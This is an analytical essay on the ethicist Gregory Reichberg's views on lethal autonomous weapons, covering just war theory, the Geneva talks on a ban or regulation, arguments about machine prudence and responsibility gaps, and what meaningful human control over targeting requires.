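# Gregory Reichberg on lethal autonomous weapons: human control, responsibility and the question of a ban

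## Who Reichberg is and what the dispute is about

Gregory M. Reichberg is a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) who works on the ethics of war. In recent years he has written about lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. He holds that machines lack the moral judgment that killing in war requires, and that humans are responsible for what their weapons do. Many people who share these views want a ban, but Reichberg thinks the campaigns for one are "increasingly quixotic" and would rather regulate the weapons and make them safer. He also thinks a weapon can be under human control without constant human intervention.

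Reichberg has not written much on lethal autonomous weapons. The claims about judgment and responsibility come from *Applying AI on the Battlefield* (2021), a chapter he wrote with his PRIO colleague Henrik Syse. The remark about bans comes from *Risks of Weaponry Integrated with Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an essay he wrote alone. The point about control is a reporter's paraphrase, from an interview published in May by Katolsk.no (2026), the website of the Catholic Church in Norway.

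### A scholar of Aquinas with Vatican posts

According to New York Encounter's biography, Reichberg earned his doctorate in philosophy at Emory University and held posts at the Catholic University of America and Fordham before his current post as research professor at PRIO. From 2009 to 2012 he ran PRIO's centre in Cyprus, where he coordinated research and dialogue on the island's division. His main book, *Thomas Aquinas on War and Peace* (2017), studies the thirteenth-century theologian whose account of just war still shapes Catholic teaching. His work on military AI came later. PRIO lists "Warring with Machines", a project he led from 2021 on AI and virtue ethics (which starts from a person's character rather than from rules or outcomes), and he now co-leads another on AI-enabled weapons.

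Since 2016 he has also been a member of the Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences, a body of scholars that advises the Vatican on social questions. He was a consultor, or outside adviser, to the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, a Vatican department whose work includes peace and disarmament. PRIO dates that role to 2020–2025, while the Catholic University of America says he was appointed in 2021. According to New York Encounter, he also advises the Holy See's mission to the United Nations in Geneva, where states have been discussing autonomous weapons for more than a decade.

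Reichberg does not speak for the Holy See, whose popes and diplomats have called for the ban that he considers unrealistic. When Katolsk.no asked him about Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, he answered as an outside reader would, introducing his interpretation with "My understanding is". If PRIO's dates are right, his term as consultor had ended by then.

### Just war, in two halves

The just war tradition is the body of moral thought on when and how people may use armed force. Writers in the tradition treat these as separate questions. *Ius ad bellum* covers the decision to fight, including whether the cause is just and whether force is the last resort. *Ius in bello* covers conduct once the fighting has started, above all the rule that soldiers must not attack non-combatants. A country can satisfy one and violate the other, as when it defends itself against an invasion by shelling the invader's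 villages.

Reichberg is not a pacifist. He told Katolsk.no that a Catholic archbishop came up to him after a talk and said that just war was a thing of the past. When Reichberg replied that he thought "the Ukrainians are waging a just defensive war", the archbishop said that this was defence, not war. Reichberg thinks they were using the same word for different things. He regards as obsolete the nineteenth-century idea that a state may choose war to settle a dispute or restore its rights, but he thinks the criteria for self-defence are still relevant.

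Autonomous weapons raise an *ad bellum* problem because leaders who can send machines instead of soldiers may go to war more readily. They also raise an *in bello* problem because a weapon that picks its own targets has to tell soldiers from civilians, often when the soldiers are out of uniform. Reichberg's interest in defence helps explain why he doesn't treat military AI as suspect in itself. In the interview he gave air defence as a good use of it and said that software able to identify combatants could also identify non-combatants and protect them.

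### What counts as an autonomous weapon

States have not agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, gives the common description as a weapon that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. Governments dispute almost every word of this, and they also disagree about the word "lethal". China, Israel, Russia and the United States want to keep it. Most states want to drop it because lethality depends on how a weapon is used, and a treaty limited to lethal systems might miss those that only injure people or destroy property.

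States also disagree over the word "identify". India, Japan and Singapore say that a system counts as autonomous only if it identifies, selects and engages targets on its own, because a looser definition could include guided missiles. New Zealand, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and others reply that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that adding the word would narrow the talks too much. Bruun and colleagues see states' interests behind this dispute over wording, since the definition determines which existing weapons a future agreement would affect.

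Reichberg and Syse use different terms, taken from the defence analyst Paul Scharre, that describe where the human stands in the "loop" from detecting a target to firing at it.

- **In the loop:** a human must approve each attack. A drone's software might mark a vehicle as hostile, but nothing happens until the operator fires.
- **On the loop:** the system can attack by itself while a human supervises and can veto. The US Navy's Aegis system can run this way, firing at incoming missiles while the crew watches and stands ready to stop it.
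- **Out of the loop:** a human only activates the system. The Israeli-made Harpy searches an area for enemy radars and destroys those it finds, though nobody has picked out a particular radar beforehand.

Reichberg and Syse point out that these are ways of operating a weapon and not necessarily kinds of weapon, because one machine may be able to run in all three. This makes a ban harder to draft, since a permitted drone and a forbidden one may differ only in a software setting, which is harder for an inspector to check than the number of missiles in a warehouse.

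People have already died in attacks with no human in the loop. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a swarm of ten Ukrainian drones that killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut about two years earlier. These were probably the first such deaths. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said of the chosen area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". In July 2026 an autonomous drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. The Asser Institute (2026), the Dutch legal research centre where Castellanos-Jankiewicz works, identifies the drone as Russian.

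Decision-support systems, which recommend targets or actions while a human gives the order, fall outside all these definitions. In his solo essay, Reichberg treats them as a danger in their own right, because a person with seconds to decide may go along with the machine. He added that such programs were already in wide use, whereas weapons that rely on deep learning (the kind of AI that learns its own patterns from large amounts of data) were mostly still in development. The strikes in Ukraine have made his claim about deep-learning weapons outdated, but they don't weaken his concern about decision support.

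### Meaningful human control

Campaigners use the phrase "meaningful human control" for what autonomous weapons could remove. Human Rights Watch (2025), which co-founded the campaign Stop Killer Robots, says both organisations have consistently called for it. It is a standard for how much humans must understand, decide and be able to stop when a weapon uses force, but there is no agreement on where the standard lies. A commander who knows what a weapon will attack, and has confined it to one square kilometre for ten minutes, has some control over it, and the dispute is about whether that is enough.

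Some states say that the laws of war already require meaningful human control. Bruun and colleagues take this view to imply constant, analytical decision-making by a human, which is close to what Reichberg, in the reporter's paraphrase, says control need not involve. But this is a demanding reading, and someone could insist on meaningful control while still letting a weapon run within limits that a human set beforehand. That position is much closer to Reichberg's.

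Other states prefer to say that the human role depends on the circumstances. The chair of the Geneva talks proposed the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" as a compromise, and by 2025 most states had accepted it, but they then disagreed about its legal force. Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross said that existing law already implies such a requirement. The United States said that judgment and control are useful guidance for obeying the law, but not legal duties in themselves. In an article that PRIO summarises, Jovana Davidovic, who leads the current PRIO project with Reichberg, criticises most policy proposals for relying on vague calls for "meaningful human control" or "appropriate human judgment".

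### How Geneva decides

The forum for these arguments is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 parties. Its prohibitions and restrictions are in attached protocols, and a protocol on autonomous weapons would be the sixth. Since 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has done the detailed work for the parties. Its mandate for 2024–2026 was to formulate "by consensus" the elements of an instrument, without deciding in advance whether it would be legally binding. In 2026 the group had five days of meetings in March and five from 31 August to 4 September.

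Consensus means that a proposal passes only if no party objects. Any single government, including those with the most advanced weapons, can therefore block a protocol or even the decision to start negotiating one. The advantage is that the military powers are behind anything the group does adopt, but the rule also pulls the wording towards what the most reluctant state will accept.

The experts have agreed that the laws of war apply to LAWS, and that humans must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons because accountability cannot pass to a machine. They therefore share Reichberg's view that humans answer for what weapons do, though this agreement does not extend to which humans. Support has also grown for a two-tier scheme that would prohibit systems nobody could use lawfully and restrict the rest. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the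 chair's draft, while others replied that existing law was enough.

According to Katja Creutz of the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, most states have called for regulation, while civil society groups have pressed for a pre-emptive ban. The UN Secretary-General urged states in 2023 to conclude a binding agreement by 2026. The last chance to meet that date within the CCW was the convention's review conference, scheduled for 16–20 November according to Travers's *Regulating 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Stop Killer Robots (2026) had asked states to use the conference to approve a mandate for negotiating a protocol. States that fail to get consensus could take the matter to the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote, or write a treaty outside the UN, as others did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The military powers could still decline to join any resulting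 treaty.

### What Reichberg's texts can prove

The 2021 chapter is the fullest statement but the hardest to use. Reichberg and Syse present it as a survey, and most of it sets out other people's arguments: that robots would fight more lawfully because they feel no rage, that emotion supports good judgment, that death by machine violates human dignity, and that soldiers must share the risks of combat. Quoting any of these as Reichberg's own opinion would be a mistake. Elsewhere in the chapter, the two clearly give their own view that AI is a tool without agency, and that blame for any wrongdoing must go back to the people who propose, design, operate or direct its use.

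It is harder to tell whether Reichberg and Syse endorse their argument from prudence, the trained ability to judge rightly what to do in a particular case. The chapter presents it as one of several objections to LAWS. But they draw on Reichberg's book on Aquinas to make it, and they state its conclusion flatly, without the replies they attach to the arguments about dignity and shared risk. It is fair to treat it as a view they hold, with the caveats that the chapter is jointly written and Reichberg's solo essay doesn't repeat the argument. The chapter doesn't show what either of them thinks of a ban, because they set the legal questions aside at the start.

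The source for that is his solo essay, a five-page response in the journal *Existenz* to *Future Peace*, a book by the retired US Air Force general Robert Latiff. The volume is marked Spring 2022, but the journal first published the essay on 22 February 2024, and Reichberg can't have finished it before May 2023, because he cites an article from that month. The line about quixotic bans comes in the last paragraph. His reason is that states are very unlikely to abandon weapons that matter more and more to their military planning. This is a judgment about what governments will do, and it doesn't show that he would oppose a ban if one were achievable.

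Reichberg and Syse's second chapter that year, *Ethical analysis of AI-based systems for military use* (2024), gives much more attention to decision support. Among other problems, they discuss automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking. They again survey the arguments for and against autonomous weapons. Their own recommendations are for rigorous testing early in a system's design and changes in response to what users report during training. The chapter is good evidence that Reichberg's concern with safety was more than a passing remark in a book review, but weaker evidence of his position on LAWS.

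The Katolsk.no interview, dated 31 May 2026, is recent and mostly in Reichberg's own words. "The use of AI in military operations is not necessarily wrong", he says there. But the reporter only paraphrases his view on control, writing that he believes it "does not necessarily have to mean continuous human intervention", and gives no example. Reichberg could mean that a supervisor who can veto an attack is enough, or he could hold the very different position that nobody need watch at all once a commander has set the limits.

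Davidovic, Reichberg and Mitt Regan later wrote a PRIO policy brief, *Maintaining control over lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), which offers clarifications on the GGE's report. PRIO's list of publications places it near a commentary on the US midterm election results, which suggests that it appeared in November. In the *Existenz* essay, Reichberg had already taken up his two co-authors' proposal that states publish their criteria for testing AI-enabled weapons, to reassure rivals that caution will not put them at a disadvantage.

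## Whether a machine can judge rightly in battle

Reichberg argues that machines lack the judgment for war, in reply to people who think machines would fight better than soldiers. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin set out the opposing view in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). He thinks a robot could obey the laws of war more reliably than human soldiers, who often break them, though he doesn't expect it to behave perfectly in battle.

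### The case for machines

Arkin's evidence about soldiers includes a 2006 report by the US Army's Surgeon General on troops in Iraq. About 10% of soldiers and marines said they had unnecessarily hit or kicked non-combatants or damaged property. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect. Nearly half the soldiers (45%) and most of the marines (60%) would not commit themselves to reporting a comrade who hurt or killed an innocent non-combatant. Angry troops were about twice as likely to mistreat non-combatants.

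A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until the target is confirmed. It feels neither rage nor panic. Arkin also thinks it could avoid "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe, which may help explain why the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He adds that robots will have better sensors, combine information faster, and be able to report violations by the soldiers beside them.

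All this was a forecast, and Arkin said it was "too early to tell" whether the research would succeed. He listed what was still missing, including software good enough at telling combatants from non-combatants.

The philosopher B. J. Strawser defends a "principle of unnecessary risk", which holds that a commander pursuing a good goal must not expose their own soldiers to lethal danger that does nothing to achieve it. If a drone can do a pilot's job equally well, the commander ought to send the drone. Reichberg and Syse report Strawser as saying that using "increasingly autonomous weapons" may be a duty if it saves lives. But according to The Other Side of History's *Review of Strawser's "Moral Predators"* (2024), his 2010 paper covers only weapons with a human in or on the loop, and recommends that Western countries ban fully autonomous ones. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting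 for the Right Reasons* (2015), Purves, Jenkins and Strawser find a parallel argument for fully autonomous weapons compelling, but raise two objections of their own to those weapons.

James Cook, whom PRIO describes as head of philosophy at the US Air Force Academy, belonged to Reichberg's "Warring with Machines" project. His warning against romanticising risk comes from his review of *Killing Without Heart*, by the fighter pilot M. Shane Riza. According to Handley (2013), another reviewer, Riza wants a return to the ethos of a warrior class. Cook replies, in Reichberg and Syse's summary, that there is nothing to admire in risk and death when technology can protect soldiers better and strike more accurately. Neither Cook's argument nor Strawser's requires a machine to have good judgment of its own, so it is left to Arkin to defend that claim.

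### The argument from prudence

Reichberg and Syse set against this an argument from Aristotle and Aquinas:

1. Battle is unpredictable. Soldiers have to deal with terrain, weather and weapons that don't work as planned, and above all with opponents who have free will and may do something else.
2. No reasoning done beforehand can therefore settle what to do in a particular case. Socrates hoped that virtue would turn out to be a kind of knowledge, and Reichberg and Syse see ethical algorithms as the latest version of that hope.
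3. A will that desires the good makes up for the missing knowledge. The intellect supplies a general truth, such as that one must never intentionally harm non-combatants. The will is concerned with particulars ("I do not want to harm this person"), and it directs attention to what matters morally in the scene.
4. Someone who has both the understanding and the well-ordered will has prudence.
5. Machines may imitate human thinking, but they will never have a will.
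6. LAWS therefore can't have prudence, and cannot be "a trustworthy substitute for human combatants".

The argument depends mostly on the third step. Suppose a car is speeding towards a checkpoint. A soldier who badly wants not to kill a family will look for children in the back seat, while one who merely knows the rule against attacking civilians may look only at the car's speed. The first soldier knows the rule too, but caring about it changes what that soldier notices.

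Aquinas called the kind of prudence that war requires "military prudence" (*prudentia militaris*). In the *Summa Theologiae* he answers the objection that war is a craft by saying that it is one insofar as it has rules for using things like arms and horses, but that it belongs to prudence insofar as it serves the common good. Courage carries out the fighting, he adds, while prudence directs it, especially in the commander. This leaves more room for autonomous weapons than Reichberg and Syse's conclusion suggests. A horse, like a machine, has no prudence, yet a prudent commander can use one well. Aquinas's account counts most strongly against a machine that replaces the commander's judgment, and less clearly against one that works within limits the commander has set.

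Reichberg and Syse accept the premise about machines and the will, and probably the conclusion too. They say in their own voice in the chapter that free will in a machine is "in all probability impossible", because its underlying architecture binds it. There is still reason to be careful about calling the whole argument theirs. In a footnote, they concede that the claim about the will is "not self-evident", and say that defending it would take them too far from their topic and that they aim only to describe one argument against LAWS.

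### Does good conduct require prudence?

Arkin can grant that machines have no will. In *A roboticist's perspective on lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2017), he notes that only philosophers take "autonomy" to imply moral agency and free will. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) also concedes the point, saying that military robots "inherit their goals from us". The disagreement is over whether a weapon without a will must behave worse than a soldier who has one.

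The argument from prudence doesn't show that a machine must judge worse than a soldier, because it compares the machine with a prudent person, and many soldiers aren't prudent. Aristotle thought the young couldn't have prudence, since it takes long experience, and armies are full of young people. Arkin lists "youth and immaturity of troops" among the causes of war crimes. A nineteen-year-old whose friend died that morning has a will, but it may direct their attention towards revenge. If a machine killed fewer civilians than soldiers like this, its lack of prudence would be a poor reason to send the soldiers instead.

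Reichberg and Syse could still argue that a machine isn't "trustworthy", because it might do well on average and still fail terribly in a case that nobody foresaw. They describe a Soviet officer whose computer reported an American nuclear attack with its highest level of confidence. He suspected a fault and called the operators of the ground-based systems, who had detected nothing. The computer had mistaken light reflected off clouds for a missile. A machine that acted on that confidence level would have passed on the alarm. On the Vincennes, by contrast, people trusted their own reading of events too much. Still, copies of one program share its faults, so a thousand drones would be more likely than a thousand soldiers to make the same mistake on the same day. This is a good reason for caution, even about a machine with a better average record than soldiers. But it concerns reliability, and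 better testing could weaken it without giving the machine a will.

The two sides are closer on another example in the chapter, taken from a 2008 report for the US Navy. A robot must obey Isaac Asimov's rule that it may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It sees someone holding a knife over a wounded fighter. The rule is clear enough, but to apply it the robot has to work out whether the person is a surgeon or a killer. Reichberg and Syse's argument implies that a soldier who cares about the wounded fighter will look for the right signs, such as bandages or a medic's armband. Arkin would say that the robot can wait and look more closely, while a frightened soldier may shoot on seeing the knife.

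Arkin's answer works well if the person is a surgeon, but if the person is a killer, holding fire lets the wounded fighter die, so it isn't always the safe choice. The answer from prudence is weak for a different reason. The surgeon is protected if somebody or something recognises surgery, and Reichberg and Syse don't prove that only a being with a will could recognise it.

Purves and colleagues object that even a robot that got every such case right wouldn't act for the right reasons. They compare it to a sociopathic soldier, whom moral reasons don't move, and they think it would be troubling to fight wars with large numbers of such people. But they don't want an absolute ban, and they accept that much better conduct by machines could outweigh the objection. On this view, the machine's lack of a will is a moral reason against using it, which one has to weigh against the lives it might save.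 That seems a more defensible conclusion than Reichberg and Syse's.

The chapter also describes technical limits, some of which no longer apply. In 2021 Reichberg and Syse wrote that machines were largely unable to tell whether a person was angry or afraid. They also wrote that a solution to "black-boxing", the difficulty of predicting how an algorithm will respond to unexpected circumstances, was "well off in the future". General-purpose AI models can now describe a photograph of a surgical operation, so the case of the surgeon is much easier for a machine than it was in 2008, at least in good light.

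The evidence from the war in Ukraine is less encouraging. Drones launched to kill everything in a chosen area need little ability to discriminate, because they rely on people to pick the right area. The drone that killed civilians in Zaporizhzhia either failed to recognise them or had no means of doing so. These attacks don't give an error rate to compare with soldiers'. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, still describe whether such weapons can outperform humans as an "ongoing debate".

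### Emotion, dignity and shared risk

Reichberg and Syse report three more objections of principle. One is that soldiers need emotion to judge well. Mercy can lead them to spare an enemy whose death would achieve nothing, or to refuse a wrongful order. If someone reprogrammed an autonomous weapon to commit atrocities, it would have no feelings to make it resist.

Emotion also leads soldiers to abuse civilians, as Arkin's figures on anger show, but those figures don't answer the point about orders. A government that wants a massacre currently needs many people willing to carry it out, and some may refuse. With autonomous weapons it would need far fewer. Arkin doesn't rule out emotion entirely, as his list of unsolved problems includes "affective processing" to help a robot correct itself after a violation. Reichberg and Syse leave the matter open, and end by asking how far the Stoic ideal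 of calm neglects what emotions contribute to moral understanding.

The objection from dignity, which the Holy See also uses, is that a soldier should be killed only if a human being directly decides to do it. Johnson and Axinn, whom Reichberg and Syse quote, compare a robot to "a high-tech mousetrap". The objection draws on Thomas Nagel's idea that even hostility in war is a relation between persons, in which I attack you because of what you are doing to me. Reichberg and Syse report the reply that high-altitude bombing and booby traps kill just as impersonally, and that few people want to ban them for that reason.

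Reichberg and Syse also point out a problem with Johnson and Axinn's exception for defensive machines, which may shoot anyone who enters a forbidden zone after ample warning. Soldiers know that a battlefield is dangerous in the same way, so the same reasoning would permit machines that attack them there. Reichberg and Syse make this criticism in their own voice, which suggests they find at least this version of the objection weak.

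Robert Sparrow argues in *Robots and Respect* (2016) that the strongest form of the dignity argument works only if the robot itself does the killing. If a human kills by means of the robot, whether this disrespects the enemy depends largely on convention. Sparrow still thinks enough of the argument remains to support a prohibition. But Reichberg and Syse regard AI as a tool without agency, so they can't use the strongest form of the argument.

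The objection from shared risk starts from the moral equality of combatants, the idea that soldiers on both sides have the same rights whatever their cause. On this view, they may kill one another because each is in danger from the other, so an army that sends only robots loses its right to kill. Reichberg and Syse explain the idea with a passage from Reichberg's book, but they also report several replies.

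One reply is that robots might eventually fight only robots. They credit this idea to Arkin, though his 2010 article describes mixed teams of humans and machines, but they reject it. Unless the side whose robots lose surrenders, its people will have to fight the winner's machines. The other replies are stronger. Some philosophers deny that combatants are morally equal, and say that the side with the just cause may protect its soldiers completely. Strawser says that a just combatant "owes nothing" to an unjust one when it comes to exposure to danger. 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2014) quotes him on the long history of weapons that move soldiers further from their enemies, and it is hard to see why the wrong would begin with robots and not with archery. Cook's argument works even if combatants are morally equal.

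Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, judge a weapon by whether it redistributes risk fairly, and they think some autonomous weapons will. This seems a better test than whether both armies are in equal danger, because it can take account of what happens to civilians.

### The freedom not to shoot

The legal scholars Shany and Shereshevsky accept for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons might follow the rules better than humans, but oppose them anyway. They argue that the laws of war permit soldiers to attack legitimate targets but don't oblige them to, so a soldier can always decide not to shoot. An autonomous weapon, in their view, would systematically use all the force the law allows.

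Shany and Shereshevsky take their main example from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War, by way of the philosopher Michael Walzer. Orwell saw an enemy soldier running along a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers. He had every right to shoot but didn't, partly because a man holding up his trousers "isn't a 'Fascist'" but a fellow creature. Shany and Shereshevsky value a person's ability to act differently, for any reason or for none that the person can explain. They don't rest their case on compassion, because they know the reply that soldiers are also cruel.

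In his article, Arkin cites an old US Army study in which only 15% of the men interviewed had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, though historians have since disputed the figure. He also reports that half of the fighter pilots in Korea never fired their guns. He lists both under "human failings", but Shany and Shereshevsky would presumably regard some of that restraint as humanity worth keeping.

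Shany and Shereshevsky want the decision to spare an enemy to stay open until the last moment. Programming a weapon to spare anyone who is undressed, or to let one target in ten go, wouldn't achieve this, because someone would have chosen those rules in advance. A harder problem for them is that, if the machine killed fewer civilians, keeping a soldier's freedom to spare an enemy would mean more civilian deaths, and those civilians have a stronger claim to protection than the enemy soldier does. Their argument is most convincing where autonomous and human-controlled weapons protect civilians about equally well.

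Reichberg doesn't make this argument in the 2021 chapter, though it would help him, since it doesn't depend on machines being less accurate than soldiers. But it would also commit him to Shany and Shereshevsky's standard, which requires a human who can intervene in the targeting decision during the attack and so rules out weapons that a human only activates. Reichberg reportedly said that control need not mean continuous intervention, so it is unclear whether he would accept that standard.

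## What human control requires and who answers for a killing

Reichberg and Syse's premise that AI is a tool matters for responsibility because a machine without a will can't be guilty of anything. If it kills the wrong person, the blame has to go to somebody else. They base the premise on the idea that agency in the proper sense requires self-awareness and the ability to set goals, which AI lacks even when it runs by itself and learns from its earlier decisions.

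They assume this about AI for the foreseeable future and don't defend it at length. The chapter doesn't settle the harder question of which of the people who propose, design, operate or direct a weapon should answer for a particular killing.

### The responsibility gap

Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that there may be nobody to blame when an autonomous weapon wrongly kills people. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs enemy soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned that it could attack the wrong targets, and they can't predict everything a learning system will do. The officer who launched it didn't order this attack, and the more autonomous the weapon is, the less the officer's orders determine what it does. Punishing the machine makes no sense, since it can't suffer. Sparrow thinks a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths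 in it, so he concludes that using such weapons is unethical.

This worry about a "responsibility gap" is harder for Reichberg and Syse to dismiss because, on their own chapter's account, responsibility is clearest for the weapons that would be least suited to a real battle. They borrow a distinction between two ways of programming a robot. With "operational morality", the designers foresee every situation and program the right response, which leaves the lines of responsibility "crystal clear". But battlefields are too disorderly for that, so LAWS would need "functional morality", a capacity to assess situations that nobody foresaw.

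The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) replies that a weapon's unpredictability doesn't remove human responsibility for what it does. Politicians and commanders are morally responsible for the result if they used a weapon that they knew, or should have known, might do something terrible. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility. Most people likewise hold drunk drivers responsible even though the drivers can't predict whom they will hit.

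Miller's reply works when using the weapon was reckless. But suppose a weapon had passed years of honest testing, a commander used it exactly as instructed, and it still attacked soldiers who were surrendering. It would be unfair to call the commander a murderer. One could call the deaths an accident, like those from a shell that falls short because of a faulty charge, and few people think such accidents make artillery immoral. Sparrow's argument seems too strong if it requires a culprit for every death. Still, if machines do more of the targeting, more of the wrongful killings may be accidents for which nobody is to blame.

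### Shared responsibility

Miller also argues that several people can be responsible for one killing. A soldier reports a man who seems to be burying a bomb. Analysts study close-up drone video and confirm the report, their commander gives the order, and an operator fires. In Miller's view, each of them is responsible for their own part and also, jointly with the others, for the man's death. Sharing the responsibility doesn't make anyone's part of it negligible. If the killing were wrong, the commander would normally deserve a heavier punishment than the operator, and people who merely failed to stop or report the others might be liable too. Armies can also prevent gaps in responsibility by creating roles with a duty to check particular things.

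This works well for a drone crew, but less well for everyone who contributes to an AI weapon. Miller defines a joint action as one in which people knowingly work towards an end they share. A programmer who wrote image-recognition software for a delivery company may not know that it ended up in a drone. Such a case is plausible because much of the most advanced AI comes from private companies and goes into military systems as components, as Regan and Davidovic (2023) note in *Just Preparation for War and AI-Enabled Weapons*. The programmer is one of the designers to whom Reichberg and Syse trace responsibility, but hardly shares in the killing as the drone operator does.

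Ingvild Bode, who studies how militaries use AI, sees a deeper problem. In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, she describes agency as spread across many places and networked systems, and warns against treating this as a simple problem to solve. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) adds that leaders may welcome the confusion. Confidence scores and approval procedures can become a "moral car wash" that lets leaders feel a killing was technically authorised and not really their own act.

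Tracing responsibility back to humans is therefore only a start. To know who should answer for a killing, an army has to give named people specific duties before it uses the weapon, along with enough time and information to carry them out.

### Control without constant intervention

Katolsk.no paraphrases Reichberg as saying that control need not mean continuous intervention, but the paraphrase doesn't specify how much intervention he would require. He approves of air defence systems such as Aegis, so he presumably accepts some weapons that don't need a human to approve each attack. This doesn't show that he would accept a weapon that nobody can stop after launch.

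Miller would not. He wants to prohibit out-of-the-loop weapons, and he prefers a human in the loop wherever that is practical. But he would allow some weapons with a human on the loop, and he distinguishes three cases:

- People have enough time and information to judge each attack and override it.
- So many attackers arrive at once that nobody could judge them one by one. A commander can still decide whether to let the weapon begin, and can stop it at any point.
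- A single attacker comes so fast that a person could physically stop the weapon but couldn't make a reliable judgment first. Firing may harm civilians nearby, but many more will die if the attacker gets through.

Miller thinks commanders could be right to use the weapon even in the last two cases, depending on what is at stake. The case of the fast attacker makes his ban on out-of-the-loop weapons harder to defend. Someone with a stop button but no time to think has very little control. If careful planning by commanders can make up for this, it is hard to see why such planning could never justify a weapon without the button. Miller says it is "very difficult to see" why anyone would design such a weapon, but one reason, which Reichberg and Syse mention, is that enemies can jam the link to a human operator, and deep under the sea there may be no link at all.

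Nathan Wood (2026; first published online November 2025) defends weapons that nobody can guide or override after launch. He calls some versions of meaningful human control a "ban in disguise". If humans had to control every attack directly, armies would have to give up anti-missile systems they have used for decades.

Wood thinks people can exercise control before launch. His main example is an anti-tank weapon that finds its targets by radar, sound and ground vibrations. It can tell a tank from a car, but not from a bulldozer. A commander who knows this can keep it away from building sites and farms, or use it at night, when enemy tanks are in the field but farmers probably aren't. The army can also limit its range, give it a small warhead and program it to switch off after an hour. Wood borrows a distinction between the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries out its rules, and the "policy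 loop", in which people set them. He thinks control depends on the policy loop. A weapon used in this way is "will-extending", because it carries out what its user has already decided, whereas a "will-offloading" system replaces the user's will.

On this view, the person who launched the weapon is clearly responsible for what it does. This also fits how people think about simpler weapons. Someone who fires a rifle blindly into the air can't predict where the bullet will land, but Wood says they still control the rifle and are using it criminally.

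Control in Wood's sense, however, does little to protect civilians if the commander's forecast is wrong. A farmer may take out a tractor at midnight to escape the fighting. A supervisor watching a video feed could call off the attack, but Wood's commander couldn't stop it after launch. Wood also assumes that the people using these weapons are acting in good faith and that the weapons don't learn during a mission. The assumption about good faith matters a great deal, because a weapon can stay within its limits and still cause wrongful deaths if people set those limits badly. Miller says that Israeli forces in Gaza seem to use AI targeting with an extremely permissive rule, which puts tens of civilians at extreme risk for each terrorist targeted. If so, the wrong lies in the number people chose, and better software wouldn't correct it.

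Wood's argument is one way to make sense of Reichberg's remark about control, but there is no evidence that Reichberg accepts it.

### When a human gives the order

Putting a human back in the loop doesn't solve the problem either. Reichberg thinks that reliance on decision-support systems "can lead to disastrous outcomes". Stanford FSI's *Who Holds the Reins* describes the increasing use of these systems in Gaza and Ukraine.

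Reichberg and Syse list five problems with them in their 2024 chapter, two of which are mainly faults in the software. "Overfitting" means a program has learned the peculiarities of its training data too closely. If every tank in its training photographs was in a desert, it may do badly at recognizing tanks in a forest. The "classification problem" arises because the software has to sort what it detects into categories and may, for example, classify a man carrying a shovel as an armed fighter.

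The other three concern the people who use the system. "Information overload" means they receive more information than they can take in. Besides automation bias, there is "automation complacency", in which they stop looking for signs of a mistake, usually because the system has been right so often. A better target recogniser could therefore reduce misclassification but make complacency worse.

A human in the loop may add little protection. Suppose software recommends 100 targets a day and 10 of them are wrong. A hurried reviewer catches 2 mistakes and approves everything else, so 8 wrong attacks go ahead, each with a human's approval. The reviewer has cut the share of wrong attacks from 10% to about 8%. If faster software lets the same reviewer get through 500 targets a day, and the error rates stay the same, there will be 40 wrong attacks a day instead of 8. An autonomous weapon that chose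 wrongly 5 times in 100 would do less harm per attack with nobody in the loop.

With more time and an independent source of information, the reviewer might catch 8 of the original 10 mistakes, leaving 2 wrong attacks. Engineers could also improve the software until it made one mistake in 100. A complacent reviewer might well miss that mistake, but the result would be one wrong attack instead of eight. Both improvements are worth making, and neither depends on whether the weapon counts as autonomous.

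Reichberg contrasts such software with Aegis, which runs mainly on knowledge-based systems, an early form of AI that engineers understand very well. The US Navy has tested Aegis rigorously for years and refined its crews' training, and Reichberg thinks its benefits against missiles outweigh the known risks. A target recommender that uses deep learning has no comparable record. On this view, Aegis may be safer than the recommender, even though Aegis can fire by itself and the recommender can only propose targets for a human to approve.

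Aegis is not a perfect example, though. On the USS Vincennes, an Aegis ship, the equipment correctly showed the Iranian airliner climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending. Long testing of the system had not prevented people under stress from misreading it, which supports Reichberg's view that training matters as well as software.

### What the human is there to do

Standards for the human role vary. The US asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, British policy requires "appropriate human oversight", while NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". A reviewer who catches only 2 out of 10 mistakes could perhaps satisfy any of these standards.

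Davidovic (2025), in *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare*, says that useful policy needs a careful taxonomy of the ways humans can exercise control. PRIO summarises her framework as covering the purposes, types and targets of human involvement. A policy should specify why a human should be involved, what that person should do, and which part of the system or process the requirement applies to.

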